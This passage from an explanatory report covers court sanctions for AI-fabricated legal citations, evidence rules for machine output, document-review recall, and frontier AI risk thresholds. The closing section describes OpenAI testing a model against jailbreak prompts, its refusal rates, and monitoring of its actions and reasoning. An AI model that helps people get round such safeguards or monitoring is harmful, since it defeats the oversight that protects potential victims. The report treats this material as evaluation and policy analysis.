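| Couvrette v. Wisnovsky (Oregon, 2025–26) | 15 invented cases, 8 fabricated quotations | $110,204, mostly opponents' fees | Claims dismissed |
| Flycatcher v. Affable (New York, 2026) | 14 invented cases, then more errors in later filings | Another defendant's legal fees, amount left for later | Client lost by default |

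The largest sanctions mainly compensate the other side for legal fees. *Oregon AI Sanction* (2026), by the legal data company Vaquill, divides the Couvrette total into a $15,500 fine and $94,704 for the other side's fees. In Heimkes, the whole payment was for fees. The Volokh Conspiracy's *$55K Sanctions Related in Part to AI-Hallucination-Filled Court Filings* (2026) reproduces the judge's reasoning that the defence had spent 218.9 hours on one lawyer's misstatements and the court had spent a similar amount of time, for which it was not reimbursed. Dinsmore's *6th Circuit Court of Appeals Issues Six-Figure Sanctions for Three AI-Hallucinated Appeals* puts the total in Whiting above $100,000 because it includes fees as well as fines of $15,000 for each of two lawyers.

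Couvrette began as a family dispute over a winery. In January 2025 the plaintiffs' lawyer filed a brief with two invented cases, and his next brief had seven more. The defendants pointed out the first two, but his third brief added another six. He then filed amended versions that removed the fake cases but kept the legal claims they were supposed to support. The judge called this an attempted cover-up and dismissed the plaintiffs' claims. The lawyer has since said he never used AI. He had not paid the fine by June 2026. In July, the plaintiffs appealed later rulings in the case.

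Ending a case punishes the client as well as the lawyer. Rule 11 bars judges from fining a client for a lawyer's bad legal arguments, but it does not stop them from dismissing the client's case. In Couvrette, the judge thought the client had probably used AI to draft the briefs herself. In Flycatcher, Judge Failla relied on the principle that clients are bound by the acts of the lawyers they choose. WFTV reports that a divided Alabama Supreme Court dismissed an appeal over fake citations and ordered the lawyer to pay $17,200 in fees and costs.

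The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Tennessee, chose not to punish the client in Whiting because it had no evidence that he took part.

### Why similar errors cost different amounts

The fines were $2,500 in Fletcher and $30,000 in Whiting, although the two cases involved roughly the same number of false statements. Much of the difference comes from what the lawyers did before and after each court noticed them.

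In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (Elrod, 2026), the lawyer first told the court that she had relied on "publicly available versions of the cases". The judges searched the free databases she named and found none of her quotations. She admitted using AI only when they asked her directly, and then said it had merely helped to organise her arguments. Elrod wrote that the court would probably have imposed a lesser sanction if the lawyer had accepted responsibility.

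The lawyers in Whiting refused to say how they had checked their briefs and accused the court of harassing them. Both had already been disciplined for dishonesty towards courts and were appealing against earlier sanctions. Bush added that smaller fines had failed to stop other lawyers, so part of the $30,000 was meant as a warning to the profession.

A lawyer's candour can affect the sanction more than the original mistake does. In June 2026 the Ninth Circuit, another federal appeals court, suspended a lawyer from practising before it for six months and attributed the severity to repeated failures of candour. By contrast, ABA Journal's *BigLaw firm won't be sanctioned for hallucinated cases after paying attorney fees* describes a firm that voluntarily paid more than $55,000 and avoided further sanctions, although the judge reprimanded the lawyer responsible.

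Courts have good reason to reward honesty, because a lawyer who admits errors saves everyone else the work of finding the rest. But this leniency makes the fine a poor measure of the harm. The other side has still spent hours looking for cases that never existed, so fee awards matter even when the lawyer apologizes.

### Oregon's price list

Oregon's state appeals court has come closest to a fixed penalty. In *Ringo v. Colquhoun Design Studio, LLC* (Lagesen, 2025), it set the penalty at $500 for each invented case and $1,000 for each invented quotation or statement of law. The brief had two invented cases and one invented statement of law, so the lawyer owed $2,000.

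The federal judge in Couvrette used the same rates, for a total of $15,500 (15 × $500 + 8 × $1,000). At those rates, the fine in Fletcher for 16 quotations and four misstatements of law would have been about $20,000, eight times the actual fine.

Lagesen does not explain why a false quotation costs twice as much as a false case. One possible justification is that false quotations are harder to catch. Anyone can find out that a case doesn't exist by searching for it, but that search won't reveal a false quotation from a real case. Elrod notes that fabrications now often take this form.

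The tariff makes penalties more predictable, but judges still depart from it. In a March 2026 case, its formula gave a fine of at least $16,500, which the court reduced to $10,000. According to Vaquill, the judges gave weight to the lawyer's detailed explanation and new office procedures. ABA Journal's *Opinion fining lawyer $10,000 for citing hallucinated cases* also mentions the lawyer's serious health problems.

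A penalty known in advance may not deter some lawyers, as the judge in Couvrette explained when he added the defendants' fees to the fine. Lawyers "weigh risks and rewards for a living", he wrote, and some might decide that the time a chatbot saved them was worth $500 per fake case.

### Co-counsel and opponents

A lawyer who signs a brief that someone else wrote has the same duty to check it as the writer. In *Wadsworth v. Walmart* (2025), a Wyoming judge fined the lawyer who drafted the filing $3,000 and two others who signed it $1,000 each. A Massachusetts court later cited that sanction in *Wilder v. President and Fellows of Harvard College* when it refused one of those two lawyers permission to appear.

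A lawyer who does not sign a filing has a weaker duty to check its citations. The lead lawyer in Couvrette came from California and needed a local lawyer to sponsor him in Oregon. The Volokh Conspiracy's *$14K Sanction for Local Counsel's Not Meaningfully Supervising Out-of-Jurisdiction Counsel* (2026) quotes the judge's view that local counsel need not ordinarily check a colleague's citations, but must "meaningfully participate" in the case. The local lawyer had failed to do so despite a warning from the court and serious doubts about his colleague, so he had to pay 15% of the fees, or $14,206.

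Rule 11 makes the person who signs a filing responsible for checking it, but opponents find many of the errors. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), the plaintiff spotted fabricated quotations in a government lawyer's filing. In *Flycatcher*, a lawyer for another defendant emailed the brief's author a list of its false citations, giving the author a chance to withdraw it before he told the judge. The author asked him to check the replacement, and he declined.

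A party that misses fake citations in its opponent's filings can be denied legal fees. In Noland v. Land of the Free (2025), a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 but refused to award the other side its fees, partly because that side had not noticed the fabrications. This gives parties a reason to check their opponents' citations, but it also leaves them checking, unpaid, work that someone else signed.

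### What the count of cases shows

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps the best-known list of these cases, *AI Hallucination Cases*. It includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-generated falsehoods. Vaquill reports that the list had reached 2,184 cases by 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States.

eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) recorded a rise in AI hallucination cases from 149 to 690 between June and December 2025, or about three new cases a day. The average since then has been about five a day. US decisions involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October.

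Lawyers account for about four in ten of the American cases. Most of the others involve people who represent themselves, as Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford found in an earlier analysis quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog. These litigants often can't afford a lawyer, and the threat of professional discipline doesn't deter them because it doesn't apply to them.

These counts can't be converted into error rates because nobody knows how many filings lawyers drafted with AI. The number of decisions depends on how many such filings there are, how often they contain a fabrication, and how often someone notices and a judge writes about it. At the current pace, 2026 will end with about 2.25 times as many American decisions involving lawyers as 2025. Suppose AI use doubled and the chance of detection rose by half. If the error rate per filing stayed the same, the count would triple, so a rise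 of 2.25 times would mean the error rate had fallen by a quarter. Those increases in AI use and detection are hypothetical, but the published counts don't rule them out.

eDiscovery Today doubts that better detection explains the growth, because it would also have turned up more cases from 2023 and 2024. That would follow only if people went back and checked old briefs. Once a case is over, hardly anyone has a reason to.

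For the same reason, the rising count does not prove that sanctions have failed. A lawyer who starts checking citations after reading about a $110,000 penalty never appears in the database. Many judges do think sanctions have failed. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama (2025) called reprimands and modest fines "insufficient deterrents" and removed three lawyers from a case instead of fining them. Repeat offending is better evidence of failure. The lawyer in Flycatcher cited another nonexistent case in a filing while waiting for a hearing about his earlier ones.

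### How often legal research tools are wrong

Direct tests of the tools provide better evidence of error rates. In the best-known one, Varun Magesh and colleagues tested legal research products in 2024 and published the final version of their study in 2025. The products search a database of real legal documents before writing an answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. UNC Law Library gives their error rates as 17% to 33%.

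Those figures give the share of answers that Magesh and colleagues counted as hallucinations, meaning that the answer got the law wrong or cited a source, even a real one, that did not support it. They do not show that up to a third of citations were fake, and they cannot be used to predict how many invented cases a brief will contain. The products have also changed a great deal since 2024.

A later comparison suggests that lawyers are not a perfect standard either. In October 2025 the testing company Vals AI reported that several legal AI products and ChatGPT scored between 74% and 78% on legal research questions, while lawyers scored 69%. The scores also covered the quality of sources and the usefulness of answers, so subtracting them from 100% does not give an error rate.

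Products from established legal publishers can still generate citations to nonexistent legal authority. The Oregon Court of Appeals warns lawyers of this risk, citing United States v. Farris, a 2026 Sixth Circuit decision. One case doesn't show how often this happens.

Errors may also be most common where they do the most damage. Bush quotes an observation that AI is more likely to invent a case when little or no real law supports the lawyer's argument. A tool with an average error rate of 1% could therefore have a much higher rate on the weakest point in a brief, which is often the point the judge has to decide.

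### When checking pays

A lawyer who cared only about money would check a brief if checking cost less than the expected penalty. Let c be the cost of checking, q the chance that an unchecked brief contains a fabrication, d the chance that someone detects it, and P the penalty. Checking pays when

c < q × d × P

Nobody has measured most of these quantities, so the following figures are assumptions. A brief has 30 citations, each takes five minutes to check, and the lawyer's time is worth $300 an hour. Checking then costs $750. If fabrications are independent, the penalty has to exceed these amounts to make checking worthwhile:

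| Fabricated citations | Briefs with at least one | Penalty needed if half are detected | Penalty needed if one in ten is detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 26% | $5,800 | $29,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3% | $51,000 | $254,000 |

Under the first set of assumptions, Oregon's tariff of $500 per false citation would mean an expected fine of only $75 per unchecked brief, which supports the Couvrette judge's worry about a known price. Fee awards can raise the expected penalty above the cost of checking. In *Williams v. Honl* (Lagesen, 2026), the lawyers had to pay $8,044 towards the other side's fees, and a penalty of that size has an expected cost of about $1,050.

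As AI tools improve, it becomes harder to use sanctions to make lawyers check citations. If fabrications become ten times rarer, the penalty has to be roughly nine times as large to keep a self-interested lawyer checking. Clients and courts would still benefit from the better tool, since 3% of unchecked briefs would contain a fabrication instead of 26%. But the remaining errors would be more likely to reach a judge unchecked.

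The calculation leaves out some strong reasons to check. Suspension or public embarrassment can hurt a lawyer far more than a fine, and reading the cases usually improves the argument. Lawyers can also start with the cheapest check, which is confirming that the cited cases exist. For 30 cases, this might take 15 minutes and cost $75. It would not catch false quotations, but it would pay for itself even if penalties were a tenth of those in the table.

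Courts have not said whether full checking would still be worth its cost if fabrications became very rare. If 1 in 1,000 citations were fabricated, checking every brief at $750 each would cost about $25,000 for each faulty brief prevented. That is cheap compared with the more than 400 hours that the two sides of the courtroom spent on false citations in Heimkes, but more than the $8,044 in Williams. Lagesen would probably object to pricing the harm this way. She argues in Ringo that false precedent threatens the rule of law, because courts treat people equally by following real earlier decisions.

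### Rules for the maker of the tool

Medical device law puts much of the burden of proof on the manufacturer, but sanctions against lawyers don't penalize the maker of the AI tool, even though one change to a product could prevent errors in thousands of briefs. A company that sells legal research software could have it look up every citation in a case database and hide any it can't find. This would also help people who represent themselves, who may not know that a chatbot can invent a case. Oregon's appeals court has sanctioned a self-represented litigant for relying on AI and online search engines.

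One argument against holding a tool's maker liable is that the maker doesn't decide what goes into a brief. The Ninth Circuit has pointed out that the violation happens when a lawyer signs and files, so it generally makes no difference whether software or a person invented the case. The maker of a general chatbot may not know that its output will end up in court. Lawyers might also check less if they believed somebody else was liable. The Washington State Bar Association's *Federal Court* (2026) describes a lawyer who pleaded "blind trust" in AI programs and whose corrected filing still contained some of the original false citations. The judge fined her $3,000.

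A narrow rule would avoid most of these objections. It could require products sold for legal research to confirm that each cited case exists, and require their makers to publish how often the products misquote or misread real cases. Software can check cheaply and reliably that a case exists, while lawyers would remain responsible for judging whether it supports their argument. Published error rates would also help lawyers follow the American Bar Association's guidance to match their checking to the tool.

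## Error rates in machine evidence and document search

Error rates matter more when a machine's output is itself the evidence, or when software selects which of a company's documents its opponent in a lawsuit will see. A judge doesn't need to know how often a chatbot invents cases to fine a lawyer for citing one.

### The Daubert factors

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a case about whether a drug for morning sickness caused birth defects, the US Supreme Court told federal judges to check that scientific testimony is reliable before a jury hears it. It suggested several things to consider:

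- whether anyone can test the method, and whether anyone has
- whether other scientists have reviewed it and journals have published it
- its "known or potential" rate of error, and whether standards control how people use it
- whether scientists in the field generally accept it.

The Court called this inquiry flexible and set no maximum error rate. In 1999 it extended the approach to all expert testimony and said that judges need not use every factor. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence now requires the party offering an expert to show that the testimony more likely than not results from reliable methods, reliably applied. "More likely than not" describes how sure the judge must be that the method is reliable, so it doesn't allow a method to be wrong 49% of the time. The rule doesn't set a maximum error rate for a reliable method.

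A single limit on error rates would be hard to choose. The FDA can set a limit for a glucose monitor because the monitor does the same job every time, whereas a judge rules on one result in one case, and the jury will weigh it alongside other evidence. If a matching program wrongly matches 1% of innocent people, a match is fairly strong evidence against someone the police had already arrested for other reasons, but a search of 100,000 people would turn up about 1,000 innocent ones. A fixed limit would also exclude experts whose error rates nobody has measured, such as an experienced mechanic who explains why a brake failed.

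### A DNA program and an enhanced video

*United States v. Gissantaner* (2021) shows how judges use error rates when they have them. Police had found a pistol with DNA from three people on it. A program called STRmix estimated that Gissantaner had contributed 7% of the DNA, and that the mixture was 49 million times as likely if he was a contributor as if he was not (a likelihood ratio of 49 million). The trial judge excluded the result, but the Sixth Circuit reversed. It relied partly on a study that compared DNA mixtures with the DNA of 300,000 people known not to have contributed to them. STRmix correctly excluded 99.1% of them, and most of its errors had low likelihood ratios.

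This is good evidence about the program in general but weaker evidence about a ratio of 49 million. If the program's ratios are accurate, at most one non-contributor in 49 million should score that high, but a test on 300,000 people is too small to check this. Even if none of them had scored that high, the test would show only that the rate is below about 1 in 100,000.

The DNA mixture was also unusually difficult. In 2016 the president's science advisers considered programs that analyze DNA mixtures established for three-person mixtures only if the smallest contributor accounted for at least 20% of the DNA. A judge who looks only at the overall error rate can miss this limit. Gissantaner could still dispute the result before the jury.

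In *State of Washington v. Puloka* (2024), the judge had no error rate to consider. A man accused of a triple killing wanted to show jurors a phone video that his expert had enhanced with AI. The software had added about 16 times as many pixels as the original contained. Under the test Washington's courts use, which is older than *Daubert*, admissibility depends mainly on whether experts in the field accept a method. The judge found that forensic video analysts had neither reviewed nor accepted this one, and that it used "opaque methods" to show what the model "thinks" should be there. He excluded the enhanced version. The jury could still watch the original, so the defence lost little reliable information.

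### A proposed rule for machines without experts

Rule 702 covers an expert who relies on AI, but it's less clear what happens when no expert testifies. In its May report, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, gives the example of a witness who "pressed the button" on a face recognition program but doesn't know how it works. According to the abstract of law professor Jeffrey Bellin's article, in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026), no rule directly stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty.

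The committee proposed Rule 707, which would apply Rule 702's standards to "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert if the same conclusion from a human would count as expert testimony. The judiciary's Standing Committee voted in June 2025 to publish the draft for comment. The Justice Department cast the only vote against, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judiciary to Get Public Feedback on Draft AI Evidence Rule* (2025).

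The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Meeting Agenda* (2026) records two hearings and more than 70 written comments. Williams (2026) reports in *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* that the Justice Department thought Rule 702 already covered AI and that the new rule addressed speculative future needs. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties are already offering AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. The American College of Trial Lawyers endorsed the rule.

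Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business legal group, pointed out that the term would literally include a computer printout. Others objected to borrowing a standard written for people. One witness, quoted in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Hearing* (2026) packet, wanted the committee to define standards for "machine opinions" directly. The committee's difficulty is that the same AI output would then face one set of rules when an expert presented it and another when no expert did.

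Commenters also disagreed about whether AI evidence should ever be admissible without an expert to explain it. The committee's new draft, which refers to "artificial intelligence" instead of machines, normally requires expert testimony. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof of reliability, such as "convincing validation tests and objective studies indicating a low rate of error".

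Error rates matter even more when nobody can explain how an AI system produces its output. Under the draft's explanatory note, a judge should usually exclude such output, but an expert could overcome this by describing how developers trained the system and showing, for example through validation studies, that it seldom errs. A low measured error rate could therefore partly make up for the lack of an explanation, which would make output from many modern AI systems easier to admit.

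The note gives judges several ways to assess whether a measured error rate is believable, but it does not define a low rate. Judges should consider whether the tests resembled the case at hand, whether the training data represented the people involved, whether anyone independent of the developer had evaluated the system, and whether the other side can get access to it. These questions would have been useful in *Gissantaner*, where the dispute was largely about whether tests on easier mixtures were good evidence of accuracy for a 7% contributor.

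Neither version is close to becoming law. According to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the committee decided in May 2026 not to publish the new draft for comment until it had heard from technical experts, and the Standing Committee agreed in June to leave it for further study. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. The committee opened its October meeting in Boston with a panel on deepfakes, for which it has a separate draft rule. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the discussion. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the whole project.

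Bellin's alternative relies on the law of hearsay, which restricts second-hand statements. The committee doubts this will work, because the usual remedy for hearsay is to bring the speaker to court for cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process.

### What jurors do with an error rate

Jurors may also hear about an AI's conclusion because it is part of the events in dispute. If a radiologist misses a brain bleed and the patient sues, the jury may learn whether an AI system detected it.

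Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested how this affects verdicts in a study published in *NEJM AI* in June 2025. They gave more than 1,300 members of the public hypothetical malpractice cases and asked whether the radiologist was liable. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) gives these results for the brain bleed:

| What participants learned | Share who sided with the patient |
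|---|---|
| No mention of AI | just over 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed it, plus how often its all-clears are wrong | about 33% |
| AI found the bleed | nearly 75% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version. Each of the study's five conditions had at most about 270 participants, so the difference between 56% and 50% could easily be due to chance. The other differences are too large to be due to chance.

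Bernstein thinks people tend to treat AI as "magic" and become more sympathetic to doctors who contradict it once they learn that it makes mistakes. This doesn't fully explain the third row, where the doctor and the AI agreed. Participants there may have reasoned that if the AI's all-clears are nearly always right, a doctor who trusted one acted sensibly.

A doctor who dismissed an alarm needs jurors to know what share of the system's alarms are false. When a disease is rare, most alarms can be false even if the system is "90% accurate", but jurors who heard only the accuracy figure would probably blame the doctor. Lawyers on each side therefore have good reason to argue over which error rate the jury hears. Even the false-alarm share can't show whether the doctor looked carefully at the scan in question.

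The same team's next experiment suggests that blame also depends on how the radiologist used the AI. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 participants read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. Nearly 75% blamed the radiologist who looked at the scan only once, after the alert, compared with 53% when the radiologist had also read the scan beforehand without the AI, although the patient's outcome was the same.

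These participants read short summaries on their own. Real jurors hear lawyers argue and then deliberate, which could weaken or strengthen the effect. If the effect is real, though, it gives radiologists a reason to go along with alarms they believe are false, and their patients will have more unnecessary tests.

### Agreeing how much to find

Before a US trial, each side has to hand over relevant documents that the other requests. A large company may have millions of emails to search, and paying lawyers to read them all can cost more than the lawsuit is worth. Many companies therefore use technology-assisted review. Lawyers label some documents as relevant or not, software learns from the labels and ranks the rest, and the lawyers read down the ranking until they find few relevant documents.

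The parties often agree first on a protocol that sets out whose files the search will cover, how the lawyers will train the software and when they may stop. Many protocols include a target for recall, the share of all relevant documents that the search finds, which is equivalent to a medical test's sensitivity. Nobody knows how many relevant documents exist, so the protocol also requires lawyers to read a random sample of the documents the search discarded.

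Suppose a search finds 80,000 relevant documents and discards 900,000. Lawyers read 2,000 of the discards and find 40 relevant ones, or 2%. If the same share holds for the rest, the search missed about 18,000 documents:

recall = 80,000 / (80,000 + 18,000) ≈ 82%

A sample of 2,000 leaves a fairly wide confidence interval around this estimate:

| | Discards that are relevant | Documents missed | Recall |
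|---|---|---|---|
| Best end of the 95% interval | 1.4% | 12,900 | 86% |
| Estimate | 2.0% | 18,000 | 82% |
| Worst end | 2.7% | 24,400 | 77% |

If the protocol requires the recall estimate to reach 80%, this search passes with up to 44 relevant documents in the sample. If it requires the lower confidence bound to reach 80%, as in the trials of retinal AI, the search passes only with 31 or fewer. A protocol that specifies only "80% recall" leaves room for the parties to dispute which test applies.

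The 2% figure alone is a poor guide because it can make a search seem more complete than it was. If the search had found only 18,000 relevant documents, the same 2% would mean that it had missed half of all relevant documents.

The calculation also assumes that the lawyers who read the sample make no mistakes. If they recognise only three-quarters of the relevant documents in it, the real number is about 53, and recall is 77%. A court order of January 2018 in a lawsuit over chicken prices, *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*, deals with this better than most. It called for a sample of 500 documents that reviewers had marked relevant, 500 they had marked irrelevant and 2,000 that the software had excluded. A lawyer who knew the subject then judged all 3,000 without seeing the earlier classifications, so the test catches errors by both the software and the reviewers.

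### What courts have accepted

US courts have not fixed a minimum recall. In *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012), the first ruling to approve document-ranking software, the defendant wanted to review only the 40,000 top-ranked documents to limit costs. Judge Andrew Peck would not agree to that cutoff in advance. He said it might leave out many important documents, so the cutoff would depend on the results.

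The same year, a Virginia judge let the defendants in *Global Aerospace v. Landow Aviation* use such software over their opponents' objections. The defendants proposed a recall target of 75% and reached about 81%. The Broiler Chicken order describes a recall estimate of 70% to 80% as consistent with an adequate review but not proof of one. A lower figure might be acceptable, or a higher one inadequate, depending on how many relevant documents turned up in the sample and what was in them. This is sensible because missing one memo that admits to price-fixing matters more than missing 18,000 trivial documents.

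A good recall figure can also exclude losses from an earlier stage. In *In re Biomet* (2013), a lawsuit over hip implants, the manufacturer used keywords to cut 19.5 million documents to 3.9 million, and only then applied the software. Samples suggested that between 0.55% and 1.33% of the documents without keywords were relevant, or between 86,000 and 207,000 documents. At the midpoint of the estimates, the keyword search had missed about four in ten of all the relevant documents. If the software had then found 80% of those that remained, overall recall would have been about 49%. The judge still refused to make Biomet start again, because finding out how much the company had missed would have cost a million dollars or more. The federal rules require the effort put into a search to be proportionate to the needs of the case.

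### How well people search

Courts might have been less willing to accept finding 75% of the relevant documents if lawyers could do much better by reading everything. In 1985 David Blair and M. E. Maron studied a lawsuit with about 40,000 documents, in which lawyers using keyword searches found about 20% of the relevant ones but believed they had found at least 75%.

Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack (2011) compared software-assisted searches with human reviewers on five tasks from a government-run competition. On average, the software-assisted searches found 77% of the relevant documents (their recall), against 59% for the human reviewers. About 85% of the documents they selected were relevant, against 32% for the human reviewers. The comparison favoured the software somewhat, because Grossman and Cormack chose two of the most successful teams, one of them Cormack's own. The study doesn't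 prove that any software beats any reviewer, but it does undermine the view, which opponents of the software had tended to hold, that people who read every document will find all the relevant ones.

### Language models as reviewers

Many lawyers now use a language model for the first review of documents. They describe in writing what is relevant, and the model classifies each document and generates an explanation, so nobody has to label thousands of examples first. In October 2025 Relativity, a large supplier of document review software, announced that it would include its generative review tools in its standard cloud package from early 2026.

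Discard sampling also works for these tools, because it doesn't depend on how the search was done. Lawyers usually revise the instructions after seeing the model's errors, and if they use the test sample to do this, they need a fresh sample to measure recall. Using the model to check its own discards would also make the estimate unreliable. If it labelled only 10 of the 40 relevant documents in the earlier sample as relevant, repeating its original errors on the other 30, estimated recall would rise from 82% to 95% even though the search had found no more documents.

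Cheaper review may also make courts less tolerant of missed documents. If lawyers read 50 documents an hour at $60 an hour, reading the 900,000 discarded documents would cost $1.08 million. If a second model could read them for 10 cents each, the cost would be $90,000. An opponent who asked for that second search would have a much better argument than the plaintiffs had in *Biomet*.

### Why courts tolerate missed documents but not false citations

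A lawyer must make a reasonable inquiry before signing either a brief or a response to a document request. But a lawyer can have to pay thousands of dollars for citing one invented case in a brief, while missing 18,000 documents in a search can bring no penalty.

Checking every citation in a brief costs less in total than reading all the discarded documents, which may explain why courts insist only on the citation check, but it costs more per error found. On the assumptions above, reading all the discards would cost about $60 for each missed document, even if the readers found every one. Under the earlier assumptions about briefs, checking each citation costs $25, so if one in 100 is false, finding each false one costs $2,500, or about 40 times as much.

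Part of the reason is that a lawyer can eliminate false citations. A brief has perhaps 30 citations, and each case either exists or doesn't. No known method finds every relevant document among a million, and people reading the same email often disagree about whether it is relevant. If a court demanded perfect recall, no party could achieve it or prove that it had.

The errors also do different harm. Most missed documents add little to what the other side already has, but an invented case is a false statement to the judge, who may rely on it in a ruling that affects other people. Judges are also quite tolerant of misses in legal research. A lawyer who overlooks a helpful precedent may lose the case but won't be fined for it, although lawyers must disclose any binding decision they know of that goes against their case.

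The tolerance for missed documents covers only accidental omissions. A lawyer who finds a damaging email and leaves it out can't justify that by citing 82% recall.

I suspect part of the reason is also that false citations are easier to see than missed documents. Anyone can look up a false citation, and the judge who finds one has been personally misled. If a company's search misses a decisive memo, the opposing party will probably never know it existed. Random samples can estimate how many relevant documents were missed, but when the 40 found in a sample represent 18,000, the sample is very unlikely to include that memo.

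## How frontier AI risk thresholds are set

For frontier AI models, companies and governments set limits on things they can measure before harm occurs. The disasters developers worry about most, such as a terrorist building a biological weapon with a model's help, have not happened, so nobody can sample them the way lawyers sample the documents a search discarded to estimate how many relevant ones it missed.

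### Harm, ability and computing power

The most direct limit is a risk threshold, which states how likely and how severe a harm may be. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, give the example of a rule that a model must not raise the likelihood of cybercriminals causing X amount of economic damage by more than Y percentage points. They do not give values for X or Y, and they found no company with clear limits of this kind at the time.

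Companies use capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do rather than what will happen if people use it. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that a model counts as "Critical" for cyberattacks if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a general goal.

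Two equally capable models can pose very different risks if only vetted security firms can use one and anyone can download the other. A company that uses a capability threshold will treat them the same unless it also considers who has access and how well potential victims can defend themselves.

Computing power is the easiest thing to measure. The EU's AI Act classes a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Koessler and colleagues would use such thresholds only to pick out models that need a closer look, because computing power is a rough guide to ability and an even rougher guide to harm.

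### From a limit on harm to a limit on ability

Koessler and colleagues propose using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds. A company or regulator first decides how much risk is acceptable. It then builds a risk model, which traces the steps from an AI model's abilities to the harm, and looks for the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit.

Suppose a government decides that a new model may add at most 1 percentage point to the yearly chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack. Each year 200 criminal groups would try to use the model for such an attack, and its safeguards would stop 95% of them, leaving 10. If the model raises each remaining group's chance of success by *s*, the added risk is about 10 × *s*, so *s* can be at most 0.1 percentage points. The capability threshold is then the level of skill that adds one success per 1,000 attempts.

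The limit on *s* depends heavily on the assumptions. With 2,000 groups, it falls to 0.01%. With 200 groups and safeguards that stop 99.9% of them, it rises to 5%, 500 times as high. Nobody knows how many groups would try, so a company that wanted to release its model could assume the lower number of groups, and nobody could prove it wrong.

Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds but harder to evaluate. A risk threshold limits harm, which is what the public cares about, and lets a company treat different dangers consistently. Without one, a company could unknowingly set its cyber threshold at a point where the expected harm is a hundred times greater than at its biological threshold. Fixing the limit in advance also makes it harder to decide, once the model is ready and customers are waiting, that whatever risk it poses is acceptable.

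Estimates of AI risk are very unreliable, and a strict limit gives people an incentive to produce low ones. Somebody also has to decide how to weigh possible deaths against a model's benefits and the cost of making it safer. Koessler and colleagues conclude that risk thresholds should inform capability thresholds and release decisions but should not determine either on their own. They want regulators to define acceptable risk eventually, since a company has no particular right to decide how much danger everyone else should accept.

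Their solution relies on good capability tests, but capability tests have problems too. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, has argued that these tests are not on track to fill their role in safety policies. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a type of test that gets closer to measuring risk. Novices attempt a simulation of the main steps in a biological attack, some with the model and some without, and the testers compare their success rates. This measures how much the model helps, but not how many people would attempt a real attack.

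### Who sets the companies' cyber thresholds

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 AI companies promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. The companies could define the thresholds by capability, estimated risk or other factors. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had already published frameworks with such thresholds. In all three, the company sets the thresholds, decides whether a model has crossed them and can change the rules later.

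OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have treated cyberattacks differently. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical, and the company's leaders make the final decision with advice from an internal safety group. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework set its threshold at the point where a model helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. That is partly a risk threshold, because expected harm includes likelihood, but people can disagree about what "severe" means. The company runs tests meant to raise an alert before a model reaches that threshold. Anthropic's policy in 2025 had no formal cyber threshold, although the company tested for cyber abilities and could still add safeguards.

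AI companies can change their own safety rules, and some have. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks its framework tracks, and reserved the right to relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise not to train more powerful models unless it could ensure beforehand that its safeguards were adequate. Some flexibility makes sense, since nobody in 2023 could have written good tests for the models of 2026. But a company has the most to gain from moving a threshold when its model is about to cross it, which is also when competitive pressure is strongest.

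### How OpenAI's models reached "Critical"

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Without waiting for proof that the model had crossed the threshold, OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and set up monitoring of the model's actions and written reasoning.

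At the start of September, OpenAI designated Astra its first Critical model. Two days later it released the model as GPT-6 Astra, with stronger safeguards. So a Critical rating does not stop a release, and public safety depends on whether the safeguards work.

In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of succeeding, someone who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts are not independent, but refusals alone would not stop a persistent attacker, so it matters a great deal that OpenAI also monitors accounts and applies stricter limits to risky users.

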